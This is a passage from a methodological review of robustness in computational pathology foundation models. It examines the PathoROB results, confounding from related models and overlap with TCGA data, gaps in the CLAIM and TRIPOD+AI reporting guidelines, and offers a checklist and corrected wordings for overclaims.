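Kömen, de Jong and colleagues later extended the work to 20 models and a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 34 centres. According to the summary by Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the size of the training data. Kömen and colleagues also tried correcting the stain colours and removing centre effects from the features. Even together, these corrections didn't eliminate the loss of performance across centres, so differences in colour don't fully explain the problem.

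The correlation suggests that developers could make models more robust by collecting more slides. The strength of this evidence depends on how the models are related. The next table lists six models for which training data and a robustness score are available. The data come from Ebbert and Della Corte and from two reviews, *A new era in computational pathology* and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. The last column gives the PathoROB averages that Filiot and colleagues measured. The two scores are on different scales.

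| Model | Training data | Index, de Jong and colleagues | PathoROB average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 43 million tiles from 6,093 TCGA slides | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million tiles from public collections | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| UNI | 100,426 slides, from two Boston hospitals and a tissue bank | 0.88 | Not tested |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 slides | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | 0.93 | Not tested |
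| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering and other institutions | 1.20 | 0.86 |

The robustness index rises almost steadily down the table, but the six models belong to only three families. The family averages are 0.79, 0.91 and 1.07, in the same order as the amount of data. Three families would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

Other models are related in less obvious ways. Charlie Saillard, the first author of H-Optimus-0, also worked on both Phikon models. H0-mini is a small model distilled from H-Optimus-0, meaning its developers trained it to imitate the larger model's features. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* cites H0-mini as evidence that a small model can be more robust than larger ones. But H0-mini may have inherited some of its robustness from H-Optimus-0, since they scored 0.814 and 0.811 respectively in the tests by Filiot and colleagues.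 The two Phikon models' scores were also close, at 0.476 and 0.469, while the ten unmodified models ranged from 0.47 to 0.89.

These relationships make the correlation of 0.692 less certain. If the 20 models were independent, its approximate 95% interval would be 0.36 to 0.87. If they were equivalent to only ten independent models, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.92, and with eight it would include zero. The correlation probably isn't due to chance, but it could be much weaker than the estimate.

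Confounding is a bigger problem. Phikon and some other early models, such as HIPT, were trained only on TCGA, while the larger models were trained mostly on private hospital archives. De Jong and colleagues' test patches and part of PathoROB also come from TCGA. Zhang and colleagues audited TCGA and found that its patients and hospitals recur widely in training and test sets. Training on TCGA might make a model especially good at telling TCGA's centres apart, which would lower the model's robustness index and make small training sets look worse than they are.

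The PathoROB results don't fit that explanation well. Phikon scored 0.62 on TCGA but only 0.01 on slides from the Dutch centres, which were not in its training data. Exposure may also have affected the Virchow models, because Memorial Sloan Kettering is one of the five centres in the original test. Recalculating the index for every model without that centre would be a quick check.

The larger collections also tend to be more varied. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) concluded that diversity matters more than volume for performance in general. Its entropy measure of diversity was 3.31 for Virchow's training data and 3.97 for Virchow2's, so either diversity or size could explain Virchow2's better index. Prov-GigaPath was trained on more slides than UNI, but their diversity was far lower (2.21 against 4.03), and it later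 scored only 0.62 on PathoROB.

Comparing each model with its successor holds the developer roughly constant. The index rose from UNI to UNI2-h and from Virchow to Virchow2, but fell from Phikon to Phikon-v2, which was trained on about ten times as many tiles. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that encoders trained on over 100 million tiles did about as well at matching similar tissue across domains as encoders trained on far fewer. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found diminishing returns from larger networks, but network size is separate from the amount of training data.

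The training method can change the scores without a larger pretraining set. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains, and their average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.47 to 0.81, well above that of the unmodified Prov-GigaPath. None of the five Dutch centres contributed data to the fine-tuning.

The reported p-value for this improvement, below 0.0001, is too small for ten pairs of models, which can't give a one-sided value below 1/1,024 (about 0.001). The test probably counted each model's results on PathoROB's three datasets separately. The improvement is still convincing, because all eight model families improved, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. This cautious count treats the two Phikon models as one family and H-Optimus-0 and H0-mini as another.

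The evidence supports the correlation among existing models, but it does not show what pretraining on more slides would do. Testing that would require pretraining one architecture on random samples of different sizes from the same hospitals, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million slides, with several runs at each size.

A model with a better robustness index may not be more accurate either. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, training a simple classifier on eight slides and testing it on the ninth. Virchow2 had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide, but its accuracy of 47.2% tied for the lowest. HistoEncoder was the most accurate, at 59.7%, although its features were the most reliable for identifying the slide. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, and HistoEncoder may have benefited from its training on prostate tissue.

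These rankings will also become harder to interpret as more developers use the benchmark. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that developers of new models now publish PathoROB scores alongside accuracy. Developers who use those scores to choose between versions of a model will expose the model to the benchmark, even if they never train on its images.

### What reporting guidelines require

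A reader could trace these relationships more easily if papers reported them. The main guideline for medical imaging is CLAIM, a checklist of 44 items. Under the current version, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, authors should report:

- the source of the starting weights, if they use transfer learning (item 24)
- the names and versions of all software libraries (item 23) and every preprocessing step (item 9)
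- the value of every hyperparameter, including which ones they varied between models and over what range (item 25)
- whether they kept the training and test data separate by image, by patient or at some higher level (item 20)
- the results on external data, or a reason for not having any (item 33).

Tejani and colleagues also discourage the word "validation" and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

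A group could follow all 44 items and still test its model on images that the checkpoint was trained on. Item 24 covers where the weights came from, and Item 20 covers how the study's own data are divided, but no item covers what data the weights were trained on or whether those data overlap with the test set. The items also don't distinguish pretraining runs from fine-tuning runs, so "mean of ten runs" could mean ten pretrained networks or ten fine-tunings of one.

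*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides guidance for clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Its items on data focus on the data used to develop and evaluate a model. A group that downloads a public checkpoint may not think of the pretraining images as development data, and so leave them out of its report. For choosing metrics, Tejani and colleagues refer authors to *Metrics Reloaded*, recommendations by Maier-Hein and colleagues. Even a well-chosen metric is misleading if the model has trained on the test images.

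Authors don't always follow existing guidance either. Tejani and colleagues cite several reviews that found uneven adherence to the CLAIM checklist. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 10 of the 705 studies reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

### A short checklist for comparing related models

These items are meant to supplement CLAIM:

1. State whether the claim concerns particular checkpoints, particular source datasets or a whole kind of pretraining.
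2. Identify each checkpoint by its file name, version and checksum, and name any checkpoint it descends from.
3. List the pretraining datasets, with the number of patients and the source of the labels. Write "unknown" where the developers haven't disclosed them.
4. For each model and test set, give the closest known contact (image, patient, hospital or dataset), including contact during pretraining.
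5. Publish the preprocessing code for each model.
6. Give the number of settings tried for each model and the data used to choose between them.
7. Report the numbers of source datasets, pretraining runs and fine-tuning runs separately.
8. Give the in-distribution result and the result at every new hospital, as well as any average.
9. Next to each interval or p-value, name the sources of variation it includes.
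10. State which result would have counted against the claim, and when the group decided this.

### Three overclaims and how to correct them

Each overclaim below goes beyond the evidence described earlier, and none is a quotation. The first is about the seven public test collections in the chest X-ray benchmark, the second is about the checkpoints that Kršul and colleagues compared, and the third is about the 20 pathology models.

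| Overclaim | Version that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| "External validation on seven public datasets shows that the DenseNet generalizes to new hospitals." | "We tested the DenseNet on seven public collections. It had trained on data from five of them. VinDr-CXR was new to it, and we don't know whether it had trained on data from MIDRC's hospitals." |
| "Pretraining on ImageNet is better than pretraining on radiological images." | "With the same fine-tuning settings for every network, the ImageNet checkpoints had the highest average F1 score in 12 of 15 combinations of architecture and task. We had one checkpoint per source and architecture, and did not test at new hospitals." |
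| "Training on more slides makes pathology models more robust." | "Among 20 existing models, those with more training data tended to have higher robustness scores (correlation 0.692). Several models are related, and the larger datasets also differ in diversity and origin, so the effect of size alone is unknown." |
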